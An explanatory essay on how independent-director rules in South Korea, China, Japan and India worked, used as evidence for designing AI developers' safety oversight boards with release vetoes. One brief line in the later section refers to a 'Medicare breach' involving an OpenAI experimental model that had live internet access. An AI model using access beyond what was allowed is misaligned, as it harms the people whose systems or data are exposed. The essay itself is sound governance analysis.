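After the financial crisis of 1997–98, South Korea required listed companies with assets above 2 trillion won, then about $2 billion, to fill half their board seats with outside directors. Smaller listed companies had to fill only a quarter of their seats this way. The larger companies also needed an audit committee with an outside chair and at least two-thirds outside members.

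*The effect of board structure on firm value* (Black and Kim, 2011) uses the size threshold to compare companies that were fairly similar in size but that the law treated differently. To study how share prices reacted to the announcements in the summer of 1999, it uses the government's first proposed threshold of 1 trillion won. Shares in the larger companies rose about 15% more than shares in mid-sized ones. In the narrowest comparison, shares in 18 companies just above the proposed threshold gained about 6% more than shares in those below it when the government first named the figure.

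Black and Kim found no similar gap in six other East Asian economies, and no jump in large Korean companies' profits or growth that could explain it. These checks make it less likely that large companies simply did well that summer for other reasons. The Korean result is some of the best evidence anywhere that a rule about board structure affected what investors would pay for a company.

The rise in share prices is weaker evidence that the companies became better run. Suppose a family owns 30% of a listed company and moves 10 billion won from it to a private business the family owns. The family loses 3 billion won as a shareholder but gains 10 billion, for a net gain of 7 billion at the other shareholders' expense. If outside directors stop the transfer, the listed company's shares are worth more, but nobody has created any wealth. Black and Kim couldn't tell how much of the rise came from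 preventing transfers like this. The main lobby for the chaebol, South Korea's family-controlled business groups, opposed the reform, which suggests that the families expected to lose by it. *The Effect of Board Structure on Firm Disclosure and Behavior* (Black, Kim and Nasev, 2021) later found that the affected companies disclosed more, but found no convincing change in most of the other behavior it measured.

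The law firm Shin & Kim notes that Koreans have often criticized the role of independent director as a formality. Recent amendments are meant to give it more substance. Since 23 July 2026, independent directors must make up at least a third of the board at listed companies that previously needed a quarter. According to Chambers' *Corporate M&A 2026* (2026), they must also be independent of "persons directing the execution of business", a phrase that can cover an owner who gives orders without holding a post.

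Changes to voting may matter more. The Asia Business Daily reports that South Korea has extended a rule that caps the largest shareholder's votes in audit committee elections at 3% of the company's shares. If everyone else voted, an owner with 40% of the shares would cast 3 of every 63 votes, or about 5%. Large listed companies must also allow cumulative voting from 10 September 2026, which lets shareholders put all their votes behind one candidate. If seven seats are open, investors with 13% of the shares can be sure of filling one, so the owner may still pick most of the board but not all of it.

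### China and the Kangmei judgment

China's securities regulator told listed companies in 2001 to make at least a third of their directors independent. Most of those companies had a dominant owner, and most listed companies still do. Lin (2026) reports in *Corporate Scandals and Law Reforms in China* that 5,077 of the 5,470 companies on the mainland exchanges, or 93%, have a controlling shareholder. An analyst quoted in Shine's *High liability vs low benefit* points out that major shareholders nominate most of the candidates for independent director, which makes the candidates' independence doubtful from the start.

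For two decades, serving as an independent director in China was prestigious and fairly safe. On 12 November 2021, a court in Guangzhou ruled on Kangmei Pharmaceutical, a maker of traditional medicines that had overstated its cash by up to 88.7 billion yuan. The court awarded 52,037 investors a total of 2.46 billion yuan (about $390 million). It held the company, its founder Ma Xingtian, its auditor and several others liable for the full amount, and five current or former independent directors liable for 5% or 10% of it.

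Yicai Global's *Outside Directors of Chinese Firms Are Getting Hard to Find* puts the Kangmei directors' liability at between 123 million and 246 million yuan each. Independent directors in China earned about 81,000 yuan a year on average, so even the smaller sum equaled about 1,500 years' pay. According to Lin, Kangmei's court-supervised reorganization repaid its creditors in full, so the directors may have paid little or nothing, but they could not have counted on that when the court ruled.

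Within ten days of the judgment, independent directors had resigned from at least 20 listed companies, according to Fortune's *A Chinese court fined five independent directors hundreds of millions of dollars* (2021). Resignations were more likely at companies that regulators had recently punished or questioned. Yang found the same worrying pattern after China raised its fines for false accounts. But the judgment also seems to have made some of the directors who stayed more careful. Over the next four months, independent directors at companies with recent penalties or weak internal controls were more likely to withhold support in votes.

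Some people wanted to abolish the role of independent director in China. Caixin's *Reasons to Be Wary of Calls for Abolishing China's Independent Director System* (2021) defended it as an answer to real problems, and the government reformed it instead. Under rules in force since September 2023, independent directors must spend at least 15 days a year working at the company and can normally serve at no more than three listed companies. More than half of them must agree before certain proposals, including deals between the company and its owner, can go to the full board. When deciding on a punishment, regulators must consider what the director could have known and done.

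The approval rule is the most interesting part for AI because it gives independent directors a veto over the decisions on which the owner's interests are most likely to conflict with everyone else's. A developer could give its independent directors a similar veto over model releases. One remaining weakness is that the owner can influence who gets elected, although the 2023 rules require cumulative voting when shareholders elect more than one independent director.

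### Japan's code and India's penalties

Under Japan's 2015 governance code, listed companies were expected to have at least two independent directors or explain why they didn't. The share of companies in the Tokyo exchange's top section with at least two rose from about a fifth in 2014 to about four-fifths by 2016, apparently because many found it easier to appoint directors than to explain not having them.

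Toshiba shows why such numbers can mislead. It had adopted US-style board committees in 2003, long before the code, and had a reputation for good governance. In 2015 investigators found that it had overstated its profits by more than 150 billion yen over about seven years. Toshiba's own former finance chief chaired the audit committee, and its outside members had little expertise in accounting. The company had copied the committee structure without the expertise and independence from management that a committee needs to be useful.

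India is a better test of enforcement, because it introduced a rule first and serious penalties later. From 2000, Clause 49 of the agreement between companies and stock exchanges required a third of directors to be independent, or half if the chair was also an executive. Black and Khanna (2007) found that large companies' shares rose about 4% more than small companies' over two days when the regulator announced its plans in 1999. The penalties for breaking the rule were light until 2004, when India introduced heavy fines. Dharmapala and Khanna (2013) estimated that the rule and the fines together raised the value of affected companies by more than 6%. Other changes in those years could account for some of the gain, but the estimate is consistent with investors valuing a rule more once someone enforces it.

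Independent directors still deferred to founders despite the rule and the fines. In December 2008, the board of Satyam, an Indian software company, approved a plan to spend about $1.6 billion on two companies linked to the founder's family. Investors forced Satyam to drop the plan within hours. Three weeks later, the founder confessed to a huge accounting fraud.

Directors who resist a controlling shareholder can lose their seats. In 2016 Nusli Wadia, a long-serving independent director at several Tata companies, backed the group's ousted chairman, Cyrus Mistry. Tata Sons, the controlling shareholder, called shareholder meetings and had Wadia removed. Indian law classified him as independent but still allowed shareholders to vote him out in the ordinary way.

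### From company directors to AI oversight boards

Like independent directors, members of AI oversight boards check people who know more than they do and who may influence whether they keep their seats. But independent directors have natural allies in investors, who can vote, sue or sell their shares. Most of the people a recklessly developed model could harm own no shares in the developer. In Berkowitz and colleagues' terms, local demand for an AI oversight board would have to come from other groups, such as regulators, employees or large customers.

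The analogy also holds only if outside support made a difference for directors. India's penalties suggest that it did, and Kangmei suggests that too much personal liability drives people away. But most of this evidence concerns share prices, and the Korean follow-up found little change in behavior beyond disclosure. The evidence is fairly good that investors cared about the rules, but much weaker on whether directors prevented bad decisions.

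Finally, these supports have to differ between countries, and they do, but companies in the same country can differ just as much. Meta has a controlling owner, like most listed companies in China, whereas the founder of South Korea's Naver holds only about 4% of its shares. Someone with a small stake can still control a company, however. Lin describes Zhangzidao, a Chinese seafood company whose chairman owned about 4% but dominated it and falsified its accounts. Local public bodies held almost 45% but barely supervised him. So for any developer, the useful question is who can replace the overseers, which depends only partly on its home country.

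With those corrections, the analogy suggests that a company can copy an oversight board's written rules almost anywhere, but they will do less if nobody outside the board backs them up. Dispersed ownership helps by removing the single owner who can dismiss the overseers, but thousands of small shareholders may want a quick release just as much.

| What a company can copy on paper | What it needs around it |
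|---|---|
| Testers report directly to the committee | Employment protection, so that testers dare to send bad news |
| Members serve fixed terms | No owner who can remove them early, or a court that acts quickly |
| A release needs five votes out of seven | Enough members who don't owe their seats to management |
| Members may publish their objections | News outlets that are free to report them |
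| The committee can veto a release | A regulator, court or shareholder willing to enforce the veto |

The press can matter even when a board has outside directors. In 2011 the board of Olympus, a Japanese camera maker, had three outside directors, but it unanimously dismissed the chief executive, Michael Woodford, after he questioned suspicious payments. The company did not admit that it had been hiding losses until after Woodford took his documents to the *Financial Times*.

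Companies also choose what to copy. Siems notes that interest groups tend to shape the choice of a foreign model in their own favor. A developer's managers could easily adopt the name and meeting schedule of OpenAI's safety committee but leave out its power to halt a release.

### A US-style committee in China or South Korea

Suppose a private Chinese developer copies OpenAI's committee in full, including its power to veto a model's release. The founder holds 80% of the shareholder votes and wants to release a model that the committee has vetoed. Chinese company law lets shareholders dismiss directors before their terms end, though a director dismissed without good reason can claim compensation. A shareholders' meeting normally needs 15 days' notice, so the founder could replace the whole committee and release the model about two weeks later.

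OpenAI's committee is harder to remove because a foundation controls the company and two attorneys general can enforce the terms. Copying the committee's rules to another country would not bring either protection. The committee would be almost as easy to remove at Meta, another US company, so the problem is mainly ownership.

Unlike the United States, China has an internet regulator that already checks many chatbots before companies can offer them to the public. If the developer's charter required every refusal by the committee to be reported to that regulator, the founder couldn't quietly overrule the committee. But the regulator cares a great deal about political content, and a committee that relied on it might gradually come to do the same. The copied rule would then serve a new purpose, as Teubner predicted.

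South Korea offers better conditions because its courts and press are more independent of the government, and its new voting rules limit what a controlling family can do. The 3% cap covers audit committees, so a separate safety committee wouldn't benefit from it. A listed developer in a chaebol could instead give its audit committee responsibility for safety, since the family has the least say over who sits on it. To avoid repeating Toshiba's mistake, the members would then need to know about AI as well as accounting, or at least have their own experts.

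### A Chinese-style committee in the United States

Copying rules from China to the US would fill a gap, because US safety committees concentrate on releases, while China's ethics committees review research before it starts. Before the Medicare breach, a committee like China's might at least have asked why OpenAI's experimental model had live access to the internet.

The idea would also be familiar in the United States, where hospitals and universities have had such committees since the 1970s. As a result, many scientists already know how to prepare an application and what a refusal means. The United States would be a receptive country by the standard Berkowitz and colleagues used.

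The membership rules would work poorly when copied to another country, because they let employees hold all but one of the seats and protection from dismissal varies by country. Chinese employers generally need a reason listed in law to dismiss someone, whereas most US employers need no reason. An employee who blocked a project that managers favored could therefore be at greater risk of dismissal in San Francisco than in Shanghai. US universities can also lose federal research money if they ignore the rules for ethics committees, but an AI developer's copy of such a committee would not have that penalty behind it.

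A US developer could make up for some of this. If it reserved three of seven seats for outsiders and kept the Chinese two-thirds rule, the outsiders could block a project even if all four employees supported it. It could also require the committee's approval in its published safety framework, which California law would then help to enforce. A large AI laboratory starts far more experiments than seven people could review, so the committee would have to limit its workload. It could review only the riskiest kinds, such as tests that give a new model access to the internet, and leave the rest to the company's safety staff.
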